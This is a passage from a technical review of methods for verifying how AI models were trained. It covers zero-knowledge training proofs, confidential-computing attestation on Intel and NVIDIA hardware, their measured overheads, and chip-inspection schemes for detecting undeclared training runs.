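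This system also comes closest to binding a developer to a promise about the data mix. The developer commits to a manifest that lists the data's sources and licences and sets quotas. The proof then shows that the training batches stayed within those quotas, and it can hide which examples went into each batch. But the quotas are reliable only if the manifest is accurate, and a developer could still label a document with the wrong source.

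| System | Model | Proving time | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues (2023) | Logistic regression, about 1,000 weights | 600 s, plus 3,690 s for commitments | A full training run |
| zkDL, by Sun and colleagues | Image classifier, about 10 million weights | Under 1 s per step | Complete training steps |
| Kaizen (2024) | Image classifier, 10.1 million weights | 882 s per step | Complete training steps |
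| zkLoRA, by Liao and colleagues | Language models, 3–13 billion frozen weights | 122–249 s, plus 156–554 s for commitments | One LoRA step on one example |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning, by Akgül and colleagues | Language models with LoRA | 16.8–31.2 s per step | A LoRA run, its batches and its data quotas |

None of these systems has proved the pre-training of a large language model. The LoRA experiments use models with billions of weights, but training changes only the small added matrices.

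### A proof about slightly different numbers

Even a perfect proof from the neural-network systems in the table would cover a different computation from the one GPUs normally perform in training. The proofs use whole numbers in a finite field, where arithmetic wraps around at a large prime. Sums in the field are exact, whatever order the numbers are added in. GPUs use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits, so they have the same rounding problem that affects re-running. Freivalds' test fails on floating-point numbers even when the prover is honest, because the two sides of the equation add numbers in a different order and round differently.

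Designers get around this by converting the model to fixed-point arithmetic, in which every number is a whole multiple of some small unit. Sun and colleagues multiply each number by 65,536 and store the result as a 32-bit integer. In that format 0.1 becomes 6,554, which stands for about 0.100006. An adjustment of one millionth rounds to zero, though a floating-point number could represent it.

A developer could accept this and train in fixed-point arithmetic, and the proof would then cover the model it releases. Akgül and colleagues report that their approximations raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 2–3%. The developer would also have to give up the number formats its hardware and software are built for. Alternatively, it could train as usual and then prove a fixed-point copy of the run. Small rounding differences build up over thousands of steps, as they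 did in the proof-of-learning experiments, so the copy would end with different weights and the proof would not cover the released model.

In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang propose a way to remove this mismatch. They accept fixed-point proofs for inference but not for training, where the aim is to prove which operations the GPU performed. They would split each floating-point number into its sign, exponent and digits, which are all whole numbers. The proof would then check that these follow the GPU's rounding rules.

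This precision takes a lot of computation. "Binding AI Training Runs with Attested Hardware and Verifiable Commitments" estimates that each multiplication and addition would need about 90 constraints, the small equations that make up a proof. For Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights, checking just one matrix multiplication in full would take about 50 trillion constraints, or 14 hours on 1,024 GPUs at the paper's assumed proving speed. The paper therefore proposes proving only a random sample of the results.

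### How the June 2026 proposal would work

Before training, the developer publishes a single hash that covers a precise description of a training step and the Merkle roots of the dataset and the starting weights. The description includes the model's architecture, the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and the random seed that determines the batches. The description stays secret, and the auditor sees only its hash.

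The auditor then picks random examples from the committed dataset, and the developer runs one complete training step on them. The developer must prove that the examples belong to the dataset, that the step followed the secret description, and that it started from the committed weights. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call this the genesis proof. Because the auditor chooses the examples after the developer has committed, the developer cannot prepare the step in advance. The proof links the description to work done on real hardware, but only for the first step.

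During the run, the GPUs hash six sets of intermediate values in every layer at every step. The developer publishes these hashes in a chain, so it cannot change an earlier entry unnoticed. The auditor has already committed to a secret random seed. After the developer completes the record and the auditor signs it, the auditor reveals the seed, which determines the steps and values to check.

For each check, the developer reloads the stored weights, repeats the relevant part of the step and feeds the values into a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which is software that runs a program and proves that it ran correctly. The program is a public checker that tests whether the values match the published hashes and whether the arithmetic is right. The auditor receives the proof but sees none of the values. The authors estimate that checking the values in the virtual machine, rather than repeating the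 training there, reduces the work by a factor of about 100,000.

The developer must also keep enough data to answer the auditor's requests. One copy of the weights takes up about 810 gigabytes, so keeping the last 100 steps takes 81 terabytes, and keeping every step of a 100,000-step run would take 81 petabytes. Once the run is over, an auditor who wanted to be able to check any step would therefore probably have to let the developer recreate old weights from saved checkpoints. If the developer cannot produce a requested value, the auditor counts it as a failure and does not pick another.

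All the hashes so far come from the developer, who could in theory publish a consistent set for a computation that was not the real training run. The proposal therefore adds a network witness, a device on the cables between the training servers. Large models train on many servers, which exchange intermediate results at every step. The device would hash this traffic, and the developer would have to show that the values in its own record also appear in the hashed messages. The device could be a passive tap that belongs to the auditor or, as a weaker stopgap, a network card that signs statements about its own software.

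The scheme therefore depends on physical equipment as well as cryptography. Its security analysis assumes that nobody has compromised the tap and that the tap's operator is not colluding with the developer. The tap also cannot capture traffic between GPUs inside the same server. Nobody has yet defined a stable way to match the raw traffic to the values in the developer's record, and the authors count this among the three most critical problems to solve.

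### What the random checks would catch

The arithmetic is the same as for re-running random segments. If the developer has altered a share *f* of the entries in one table of results, *k* random checks all miss with probability (1 − *f*)ᵏ. The proposal uses 4,605 checks, so if 1% of the entries are altered, that probability is 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 10⁻²⁰. It rises quickly as the altered share gets smaller.

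| Share of entries altered | Chance that 4,605 checks miss it | Checks needed to bring the chance down to 10⁻²⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 10⁻²⁰ | 4,605 |
| 0.1% | About 1% | 46,052 |
| 0.01% | About 63% | About 460,500 |

A typical table in the Llama example has 33.5 million entries, so 0.01% of it is more than 3,300 numbers. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues leave open how small a change could still help a cheater. For the attention part of each layer, where checks take more resources, they plan only 500 checks, which would miss a change to 1% of the entries about once in 150 attempts.

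These odds also apply only to a table the auditor chooses to check, and most tables in a run would go unchecked. If 1% of the steps are bad and the auditor examines 1,000 steps, the chance of picking none of the bad ones is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 4 in 100,000. But if only one step in a run of 100,000 is bad, the same audit would miss it 99% of the time. The proof hides the data better than *ReplayAudit* does but has the same sampling limit.

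The paper acknowledges this and describes the scheme as "detection-grade", but its suggested budget of $326,000 is too small to achieve the headline detection odds. It estimates that checking one full step costs about $14,000, so checking 1,000 would cost $14 million, or 14% of a $100 million training run. The suggested budget pays for 10 full-step checks and 10,600 narrower ones. If 1% of steps were bad, the 10 full-step checks would miss them all about 90% of the time. The narrower checks would help only when they landed on the affected part of an affected step.

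### Declaring a limit before the run

The proposal also includes an "ex-ante attestation", a promise that the developer adds to its opening commitment before training and has to keep proving as the run goes on. The promise might cap the total computation or the number of steps, rule out a phase such as reinforcement learning, or limit the share of the data that a public classifier flags.

For a cap on computation, each step proof carries a running total:

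total after step *t* = total after step *t* − 1 + computation in step *t*

The proof is valid only if the total is at or below the cap. Suppose a developer declares a cap of 4 × 10²⁵ operations and each step uses 4 × 10²⁰. The run reaches the cap after 100,000 steps, and the developer cannot produce a valid proof for the next one. The attestation makes the run tamper-evident because the developer could still run more steps on the GPUs but could not certify them.

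Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues chose computing limits as the first use because regulators already rely on them. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Enforcement depends on what developers report.

Cheating on such a limit should also be easier to catch than other deviations. A developer that secretly trained a wider model would have weight tables of the wrong shape, which a single check could reveal. The network witness would notice extra steps by counting the exchanges between servers. If the developer trained on α times as much data as it declared, then *Q* random checks of the inputs would catch it with probability

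P = 1 − α⁻ᴽ

where ᴽ stands for the number of checks *Q*. Two checks are enough to catch a tenfold excess 99% of the time. A twofold excess takes seven checks and a 10% excess takes 49. The authors put the cost of such an audit at $15,000 to $25,000.

Promises about the content of the data are harder to check. The proof can run a public classifier on a random sample of the committed documents to estimate how many in the whole dataset it would flag. This check cannot find what the classifier misses, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say that catching harmful material hidden in the dataset would take much denser sampling.

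### Is the overhead 10% or 500,000-fold?

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their scheme would add 2–10% to the cost of training, and that a deployable proof of concept could be ready in about 36 months, around the middle of 2029. They also cite Baker and colleagues, who estimated in a 2025 report on verifying international AI agreements that zero-knowledge proofs would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000.

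The two estimates cover different amounts of proving. Baker's applies to the older approach, in which the prover converts the model to whole numbers and proves the entire computation. The new proposal proves only a sample of the results in a small share of the steps. Even with sampling inside each step, proving all 100,000 steps at $14,000 each would cost $1.4 billion, or 14 times the training budget. Most of the saving comes from leaving nearly all of the computation unproved and relying on the risk of a random check to deter the developer from cheating.

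The lower estimate also rests on few measurements.

| Item | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making training exactly repeatable | 1.6–8.2% | Measured on a 7-billion-weight model with eight GPUs, then applied to 405 billion |
| Hashing intermediate values | 0.5–1.5% | Estimated for improved software; the current version adds 1.6–3.3% |
| Storing 100 steps of weights | Under 0.1% | Calculated from the size of the model |
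| Proofs for the suggested audit | About 0.33% | Estimated from an assumed proving speed |
| Time to a proof of concept | 36 months | Estimated |
| Proving a run by older methods (Baker and colleagues) | About 500,000-fold | Estimated |

The measured item is the largest, which counts in the proposal's favour. It rose with the length of the training texts, from 1.6% at 2,048 tokens to 8.2% at 8,192. But the measurement used only one way of dividing a model among GPUs. Large runs often also split individual layers across the GPUs in a server, and the repeatable settings for that cut communication speed by 64–89%. The authors think custom software could avoid most of the loss, but they have not yet built it.

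The proving costs are less certain. The authors say that their assumed speed may be optimistic, and that each multiplication and addition could need anywhere from 50 to 150 constraints. Doubling the proof costs would barely change the total at the suggested level of auditing, but it would matter much more to an auditor who wanted to check 1,000 full steps.

Hardware faults add a problem that money alone won't solve. Chips occasionally produce a wrong number without warning. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect between about 100 and 1,000 such errors in a run of this size, and a single error looks just like tampering. An auditor who treated every mismatch as cheating would accuse honest developers, but excusing isolated mismatches would let dishonest developers pass off tampering as hardware faults. The paper lists telling faults from tampering as an open problem.

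### Has anyone proved backpropagation?

The proposal seems to contradict itself. It states that nobody has demonstrated a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation for a model with at least a million weights, but it also cites zkDL as having proved training for models with tens of millions.

Nobody has demonstrated a proof of training for a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, that uses the GPU's own floating-point arithmetic and matches its results bit for bit. Sun and colleagues proved backpropagation for about 10 million weights, but in a much simpler network and with fixed-point numbers. Liao and colleagues proved it through transformers with up to 13 billion weights, but they also converted the numbers from floating point, and they updated only the small LoRA matrices.

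The whole design depends on this missing demonstration. The paper calls it the riskiest milestone on the roadmap and says that a fundamental obstacle there would force a redesign of the protocol. The target is a model with a million weights, about 400,000 times fewer than the model in the cost estimates. The word "possible" in the paper's title is therefore a reasoned forecast, since nobody has yet run the central component even at small scale.

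### The parts of training it leaves out

The proposal covers the pre-training of dense models, which use all their weights for every token, because this is the simplest case and the largest single block of computation. It also argues that pre-training has to come first, because nobody can verify a fine-tuned model without verifying the model it started from. It describes the remaining cases as extensions that would not need a new design.

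Several of those cases are now common at the frontier. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, which are selected as the model runs. The developer would have to commit to each selection and prove that it was computed correctly. Some developers also train across several data centres, where different parties may control the links that a network witness would need to monitor.

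Reinforcement learning is the most serious omission for anyone who cares about a model's values. The model generates its own training material, so the proof would have to show that each recorded attempt came from the committed model and random seed. It would also have to cover the grading, which is fairly simple when the grader is a fixed rule, such as whether code passes its tests. The authors recommend starting with such rules. When the grader is a trained model, it needs its own commitment and proven training run.

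Safety training often falls into this harder category, since judging whether an answer was harmful or honest usually requires a model. A developer that uses a model as the judge could use the proposal to prove how it made the raw model, but not how it trained that model for safety. Verifiable Fine-Tuning could cover a separate safety stage that used demonstrations and LoRA, though only in fixed-point arithmetic.

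Liang and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving training out of the proof. Despite its name, their system proves how well a finished model scores on a test. The developer commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses the test texts, and the developer proves the score without revealing the weights. The auditor could use this to measure how reliably a model refuses harmful requests, whatever kind of training produced the refusals. The computation needed for the proof does not depend on the length of the training run. By adding up benchmarks of separate operations on artificial inputs of 512 tokens, Liang and colleagues estimate that proving takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion.

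Such a proof could expose a developer that promised a safety stage but released a model that behaves as if it never had one. It would not show which data or objective the developer used, or that the safety stage took place, because a model that reached the same score another way would also pass.

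## Can trusted hardware vouch for what was trained?

Re-running and zero-knowledge proofs both check the calculation itself. With trusted hardware, a chip instead identifies the program that did the calculation and signs a statement about it. Anyone who trusts both the chip and the program can then accept the result without repeating the calculation or proving it correct. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes this as an efficient alternative to zero-knowledge proofs, which it considers too computationally demanding to be practical.

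The shortcut relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area where code runs shielded from the machine's operator. Phones use TEEs to protect fingerprint data and encryption keys. Cloud companies sell them under the name confidential computing, usually as confidential virtual machines. A confidential virtual machine behaves like a computer with its own operating system, but the processor encrypts its memory so that the cloud company's software can neither read it nor change it unnoticed.

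Isolation alone tells an outsider nothing about what is running inside. The signed statement comes from a second feature, remote attestation.

### From loaded software to a signed report

*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how attestation works with TDX, Intel's technology for confidential virtual machines. When the virtual machine starts, Intel's firmware computes a hash of the software loaded into it, called the measurement.

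Suppose a regulator later wants evidence about a training run inside that machine. The regulator sends a fresh random number, which must appear in the reply so that the developer cannot reuse an old reply. The software inside the machine adds hashes, such as those of the training data and the finished weights. The processor puts all of this into a report and seals it with a secret key that no software can read. A small Intel program, running in its own protected area, checks the seal and signs the report with a key that outsiders can verify.

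The regulator first checks the signature. A chain of certificates links the signing key to a root certificate that Intel controls. The regulator then checks that the random number is correct and that the measurement matches an expected value.

The regulator can calculate the expected value by building the software itself if the code is public, but needs someone trustworthy to inspect the code and publish the hash if it is secret. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes that the evidence is only as strong as the hardware, the freshness of the list of expected values, and trust in the chip maker's attestation service.

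### Extending the chain to GPUs

Large training runs need GPUs, which for years had no protected mode. NVIDIA introduced one with the H100, a Hopper-generation GPU, and kept it in the newer Blackwell generation. Most of the design is secret, but Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed part of it in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* by reading patents and intercepting messages between NVIDIA's software and the chip.

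During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into each GPU. At start-up, the GPU combines this key with measurements of its firmware to derive a second key, which it uses to sign reports. A chain of five certificates links the second key to NVIDIA's root certificate.

Software inside the confidential virtual machine acts as the verifier. It checks the certificates and queries an NVIDIA service to see whether the company has revoked any. It then requests a signed report containing 64 records of the GPU's firmware and settings, and compares these with expected values from another NVIDIA service. If everything matches, the user can use the GPU. The virtual machine and the GPU also establish secret keys to encrypt the data that passes between them.

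The virtual machine can include the GPU's report in its own report. An outsider then has evidence that a genuine Intel processor is running known software and is connected to a genuine NVIDIA GPU running known firmware.

The chain of trust is weaker when a run uses several GPUs. Gu and colleagues report that on Hopper, NVIDIA's multi-GPU mode encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs but leaves traffic between GPUs unencrypted to preserve speed. Anyone who can tap those links could read or change the intermediate results of training. Blackwell GPUs can encrypt this traffic within a server.

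Frontier runs also spread the work over many servers. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, explain that confidential mode blocks the usual fast route between GPUs in different servers, so the data has to go through the CPUs instead. They expect a new industry standard to fix this but say the hardware and drivers it requires are not yet available for their system. Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest that each server could attest its own share of the data and a verifier could combine the results. They leave open how to handle corrupted servers and how complicated verification would become.

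### What researchers have certified so far

Aguirre and Millet's demonstration, AICert, used a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that records hashes of a server's firmware, start-up software and important system files as the server boots. AICert then ties the training code, settings, data and amount of computation to the resulting weights. Aguirre and Millet do not report the size of the model they fine-tuned or the overhead.

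A TPM does not isolate a running program, so it gives less protection than a TEE against someone who controls the machine. AICert used a virtual TPM on Microsoft's Azure cloud, so a verifier must also trust Microsoft. Aguirre and Millet write that a verifier could confirm that fine-tuning introduced no backdoors, but they list poisoned data as a problem they have not addressed. The certificate would show which data went into the model, but it would still be valid if that data contained a hidden backdoor.

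PAL\*M runs training inside a confidential virtual machine with an attested H100. For a model trained from scratch, the signed report contains hashes of the model's architecture, the dataset, the training settings, the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens) and the finished weights. The report attests that the measured training program produced those weights from those inputs. For fine-tuning, it also covers the starting model.

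A verifier can link these reports because the output hash of one stage is the input hash of the next. PAL\*M also covers compression, so a developer could tie a compressed copy of a model to the original.

The dataset presents a special difficulty. It is usually too large for protected memory and stays on an ordinary disk, where the machine's operator could swap files after the software has hashed them. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record at the moment the training program reads it. Training reads records in random order, so the system needs a fingerprint that comes out the same in any order. It gets one by multiplying the hashes together and keeping the remainder after division by a large prime:

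fingerprint = *h*(*d*₁, 1) × *h*(*d*₂, 2) × … × *h*(*d*ₙ, *n*) mod *q*

Here *d*ᵢ is a record, *h* hashes the record and its position number into a single number, and *q* is the number at which the arithmetic wraps around. If three records had hashes of 3, 5 and 7 and *q* were 11, the fingerprint would be 6 whatever order the hashes were multiplied in, because their product, 105, leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 11. The real system uses a *q* more than 600 digits long. Including the position number exposes an operator who supplies one record when the program asks for another.

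Chantasantitam and colleagues trained GPT-2, with 124 million weights, on a collection of novels. Hashing each record added about 24 minutes, or 6%, to a 6.7-hour run. When the dataset fitted in protected memory, the extra time was negligible. They also fine-tuned three models of 3.8 to 8 billion weights with LoRA, which trains only small added matrices, and the overhead was at most 2.3%. These figures cover only the hashing and signing, because the comparison runs already used confidential mode.

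The hashing should scale well. It takes about 2.4 milliseconds per 1,024-token record, regardless of model size. At that rate, hashing the 15.1 trillion tokens used to pre-train the largest K2-Horizon model would take about 14 months on one processor core, or about ten hours on 1,000 cores.

PAL\*M can also attest a statistic about a dataset without revealing the data, which could support a promise about the data mix. PAL\*M demonstrated this with simple statistics such as word lengths. On the full collection of novels, attestation lengthened the calculation from 5.5 to 9.6 hours when the data stayed on disk. A developer would need to do this only once per dataset.

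### A trusted processor that checks an untrusted GPU

Many GPUs still in use have no confidential mode. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) works around this by keeping only the most sensitive part of training in a TEE on an AMD processor. An ordinary GPU does the heavy computation, and the processor checks a random sample of it.

The system attests only that training followed a declared procedure for differential privacy, which limits how much any single person's data can affect a model. At each step, the GPU calculates how each example would change the weights, shrinks any change above a fixed limit, and sends the average to the processor. The processor adds random noise and updates the weights. A company might want to skip the noise because it makes the model less accurate.

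After the GPU has submitted its result, the processor decides at random whether to recalculate the step. If it checks each step with probability *p*, the chance of catching at least one of *M* forged results is

P = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴹ

With a 10% checking rate, the processor detects forgery 99.5% of the time when 50 steps are forged, 41% when five are forged, and 10% when only one is. The TEE protects the choice of steps and the recalculation, but like every other sampling method, the scheme is weak against rare deviations.

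Ge and colleagues' scheme handles rounding errors better than a fixed threshold does. The processor and the GPU round differently, so the processor has to accept small mismatches, and under a fixed threshold a cheat could hide a small deviation in every step. The scheme instead adds up the mismatches it finds and stops the run if the total exceeds a budget. For GPT-2, a cheat has at most a 5% chance of introducing deviations worth more than 9.5 full-sized updates without exceeding this budget.

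The team used LoRA to fine-tune GPT-2 and RoBERTa models, the largest of which had about 355 million weights. At a 10% checking rate, the overhead was 4.4–14.9% compared with ordinary differentially private training on the same GPU. Training entirely inside the processor's TEE took 8 to 9.2 times as long as GPU training.

These two results explain why the design works at this model size. If the processor is nine times slower than the GPU and repeats a tenth of the steps, it needs about 90% of the GPU's running time and can just keep up. At a 15% checking rate it falls behind, and the overhead rose to as much as 30%. For a much larger model, the developer would need many more processors or a much lower checking rate.

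Ge and colleagues treat fewer than 50 forged steps as tolerable in runs of roughly 5,600 to 15,000 steps. In their experiments, forging so few steps did little to improve a model's accuracy, so a company that wanted a better model would gain little from it. They do not claim that this holds for every attack, and they did not test attacks meant to plant a hidden behaviour rather than improve accuracy.

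### How much does confidential mode slow a GPU?

The best evidence on training comes from Asad and Grunseid, who compared confidential and ordinary mode on a server with eight Blackwell B200 GPUs, changing only the confidential settings between runs. They work for Confidential.ai, a confidential-computing company, so they have a commercial interest in reporting low overhead.

| Task | Hardware | Model | Reported overhead | Source |
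|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Eight B200s (Blackwell) | 41 billion weights, 16-bit numbers | 13% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Training | Eight B200s | Mixture of experts, about 43 billion weights | 11% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Training | Eight B200s | 41 billion weights, 8-bit numbers | 24% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Inference | Eight B200s, tuned software | Mixture of experts, 229 billion weights | About 3% | Asad and Grunseid |
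| Inference | One B200, standard software | 8 billion weights | 34–39% | Asad and Grunseid |

Confidential mode slowed training only by encrypting traffic between the GPUs, so better software is unlikely to remove the overhead. The overhead was larger with 8-bit numbers because the calculations took less time while the traffic stayed the same, so encryption made up more of each step. Asad and Grunseid did not measure training across several servers, where communication is harder, or the time attestation takes. Ge and colleagues describe the overhead of confidential training on Hopper as substantial but give no figure of their own.

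Inference figures vary much more. In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) tested two models on a single H100. Ordinary mode produced 17.7% more tokens per second than confidential mode with a 7-billion-weight model and 21.1% more with a 30-billion-weight one, so confidential mode reduced output by about 15% and 17%. They cite a 2025 study by Martínez Ibarra and colleagues that also found lower throughput in confidential mode, as well as slower switching between models.

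*ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger throughput overhead, 35–63%, for an 8-billion-weight model on an H200, another Hopper GPU. The overhead fell as the GPU handled more requests at once.

Software may explain much of this spread. Asad and Grunseid found that each command sent to a GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode, and that standard software often leaves the GPU waiting for data to return. Grouping the commands and transferring data in the background cut the overhead on one GPU to less than 1%. These fixes help less with training, where the overhead comes from encrypted traffic between GPUs.

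### What a valid signature leaves open

A measurement identifies a program but does not show that the program is correct. If the approved training script contains a mistake or a deliberate backdoor, every signature will still be valid. Attestation can show what the developer ran, but trust in the result still depends on whether someone competent has examined that exact software, including the libraries it uses.

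The measurement also describes the software only at start-up, so the signed report would look the same if an attacker changed the program's behaviour while it was running. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* that widely used machine-learning libraries contain flaws that could allow such an attack.

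Their remedy, EVOLVE, adds a small monitor that checks where the program writes its data and which code it jumps to. The final report shows whether the requested operation ran and whether anything else altered its output. The team tested it on two kinds of small classifier, which took on average 1.07 and 2.13 times as long to run as usual. EVOLVE has not yet been shown to work for monitoring the training of a language model.

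Insiders may have legitimate access to the protected area. Schambach and colleagues note that an administrator of Kubernetes, a common system for managing clusters, can enter a confidential virtual machine and read sensitive data. Their system releases decryption keys only to an application that has passed attestation, so an administrator can't get the keys through administrator access alone.

A verifier also has to trust the chip maker a great deal. NVIDIA designs the GPU, certifies its keys, signs its firmware, publishes the expected measurements and decides which certificates to revoke. Outsiders can check little of this. Gu and colleagues scanned an H100's control registers and found that confidential mode hid almost all of them from the host computer, but 1,042 still returned values. They could not determine what these were for and called on NVIDIA to explain them. They also found that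 some of the bookkeeping data passing between the processor and the GPU was unprotected, and reported this to NVIDIA.

A chip maker could deceive a verifier by certifying a key for a fake device, and a government with enough power over the chip maker could order it to do so. This is a serious weakness if the verifier is a rival state, or if the order comes from the chip maker's own government.

Physical access is a more immediate problem. Chip makers designed confidential computing mainly for customers who rent machines and want protection from the cloud company's software. When a developer trains a model on its own machines, an outsider checking the run needs protection from the developer, which controls the software inside the protected area as well as the building, cables and circuit boards.

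*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* states that a TEE is not designed to withstand a physical attacker, so a verifier has to judge the machine's surroundings separately. PAL\*M's security analysis excludes physical attacks, including secretly swapping a GPU. Researchers published physical attacks on this kind of hardware in 2025, and Intel and AMD responded that their products are not designed to withstand them. That response may satisfy a customer who trusts the cloud company's guards, but it does not help a regulator who is checking the data centre's owner, because the owner has physical access to the machines.

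The survey describes recent work that adds evidence that a machine is a specific registered one and is in a secured data centre. This would help if someone independent of the developer ran the data centre. If the developer runs it, the regulator would need inspectors, seals or chips with much stronger physical protection, such as those proposed for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees.

### Hardware or cryptographic proof?

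| | Attested hardware | Zero-knowledge proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 11–13% for confidential training with 16-bit numbers or a tuned mixture of experts, plus up to 6% for PAL\*M's hashing | Hundreds to thousands of times the original training for small models; an estimated 2–10% if the auditor samples |
| Largest demonstrations | GPT-2 trained from scratch; LoRA on 8 billion weights | Training steps for an image classifier with about 10 million weights; one LoRA step on 13 billion |
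| Whom the verifier must trust | The chip makers, whoever controls physical access, and whoever checked the software | Whoever checked the statement being proved, and the cryptography; the sampled design also needs an honest network tap |

The overhead of zero-knowledge proofs depends heavily on what they cover. The EVOLVE paper cites an overhead of 518 to 4,200 times the training time for logistic regression. Ge and colleagues say that proving differentially private training can multiply the computation needed by more than 1,000, even for models with about 10 million weights. The much lower estimate by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues relies on sampling, whereas with PAL\*M the attested software performs every step. If PAL\*M's overhead were added to that of confidential mode on Blackwell, the total would be about 17–19%, though nobody has measured the two together.

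Morrison, in *Verifiable Compute & Building Trust in Agentic Supply Chains*, says certifying a whole AI pipeline takes 10% of the computation. Morrison works for EQTY Lab, which sells the technology, and does not break down the figure in the talk.

Trusted hardware also has two advantages over the other methods. The GPU can use its normal number formats, so developers do not have to convert the model to fixed-point arithmetic. Nobody has to compare the result with a second calculation, so rounding differences and occasional chip errors are not mistaken for tampering. Ge's design loses the second advantage because it uses an untrusted GPU.

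Reinforcement learning should also be easier to cover. A TEE can run the model that attempts the tasks, the grader and the weight updates, and record a hash of each attempt as the model produces it. The developer would not have to commit to the attempts in advance or construct a separate proof for every grader. None of these systems has demonstrated this. Real runs also spread the work over many machines and often use outside tools, each of which would need its own attestation.

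The strongest argument for zero-knowledge proofs is that a sound proof remains convincing even if the prover owns the machine and the verifier distrusts its manufacturer. For training on GPUs, that advantage is still partly theoretical, because the June 2026 proposal relies on a network witness to connect the proofs to the real run, and the stopgap version of that witness is itself attested hardware.

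## Can anyone show that no other training took place?

Suppose a developer has proved, by any of these methods, that it trained a model on the declared data and gave it the declared safety training. The developer then copies the finished weights to other machines and trains the copy to comply with requests that the original refuses. The proof remains valid because it covers only the first run. A tool such as FlashProve could show users that their replies still come from the original model, but it could not rule out an altered copy running elsewhere.

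A developer can use records it already holds to prove what training it did, but to prove that it did no other training, it would have to account for every machine it could have used. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, encouraged companies to publish hashed transcripts of their large training runs, but warned that this would not prove they had not secretly trained other models.

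### Accounting for every chip

Large training runs need thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive and hard to hide. Verification researchers therefore try to rule out a secret run by elimination. If the verifier knows where all the chips are, and the declared work accounts for all their computing, none is left for another large run.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, who also made the 500,000-fold estimate for zero-knowledge proofs, divide the task into four checks:

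- The declared work happened as described.
- The declared work complied with the rules.
- Known data centres did no large undeclared work.
- Nobody has a hidden data centre, or a large scattered collection of chips, that could do such work.

Re-running, zero-knowledge proofs and attestation mostly help check whether declared work happened as described. A cheat needs to get past only one of the four checks, so the whole arrangement is only as strong as the weakest. More rigorous proof of declared runs therefore achieves little while the search for undeclared runs remains weak.

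Shavit had already sketched a way to search for other training runs. A chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls it, would pause the chip at random moments and save a copy of whatever part of a model's weights the chip was holding. The developer would keep the copy, and the firmware would store a hash of it. The developer would also keep a transcript of every training run.

Inspectors would later pick chips at random, check them for tampering and read the stored hashes. For each hash, the developer would have to supply a transcript of a training run that produces the saved weights. Inspectors would catch a developer who had no genuine transcript or whose transcript showed a forbidden run. Refusing to cooperate would count as a sign of guilt.

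These checks would be useless if a developer could train on chips the inspectors didn't know about. Governments would therefore track each advanced chip from the factory to its owner and keep a register. Shavit thought this feasible because fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make suitable chips in 2023.

Inspectors would not need to examine every chip, because a large run occupies many of them. If a run uses a share *q* of the developer's chips, and each of those chips has a probability *w* of having saved a snapshot, then *s* random inspections catch the run with probability

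P = 1 − (1 − *qw*)ˢ

On Shavit's assumptions, secretly repeating the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would occupy about 121 chips for a month, and each would have a 95% chance of saving a snapshot. If the developer had 100,000 chips, inspectors would have to examine about 2,000 of them that month to have a 90% chance of catching the run, though larger runs are much easier to find.

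| Size of the secret run | Operations | Inspections per year among 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 24,300 |
| PaLM, a Google model from 2022 | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 2,980 |
| A projected model with 1 trillion weights | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 60 |

Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could monitor ten million chips for training runs of 10²⁵ operations. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

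Shavit acknowledged gaps in the design. Companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of chips, many of which lacked the necessary security features. Some chips would also have to be exempt, because scientists use the same hardware for work such as climate modelling and nobody could reliably distinguish that work from AI training. The guarantee would then cover only the chips that the developer allowed inspectors to monitor. The scheme also needed a reliable way to detect a faked transcript, a problem that Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud studied in their work on proof-of-training-data.

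### Which checks could be ready first?

Baker and colleagues reviewed the published proposals, interviewed 18 experts, and sorted the main options into six layers. Each layer is a group of similar tools that could in principle carry out all four checks without the other layers, so each added layer gives the verifier another independent chance to catch cheating.

| Layer | How it would expose undeclared work | Main weakness |
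|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign a record of what they ran, or refuse to run unapproved work | The verifier may not trust the chips' makers, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices on the cables record traffic between chips, for comparison with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar sensors show how hard the chips worked, and the declared work has to add up to that total | Unsolved technical problems, and a need for separate trusted computers to do the analysis |
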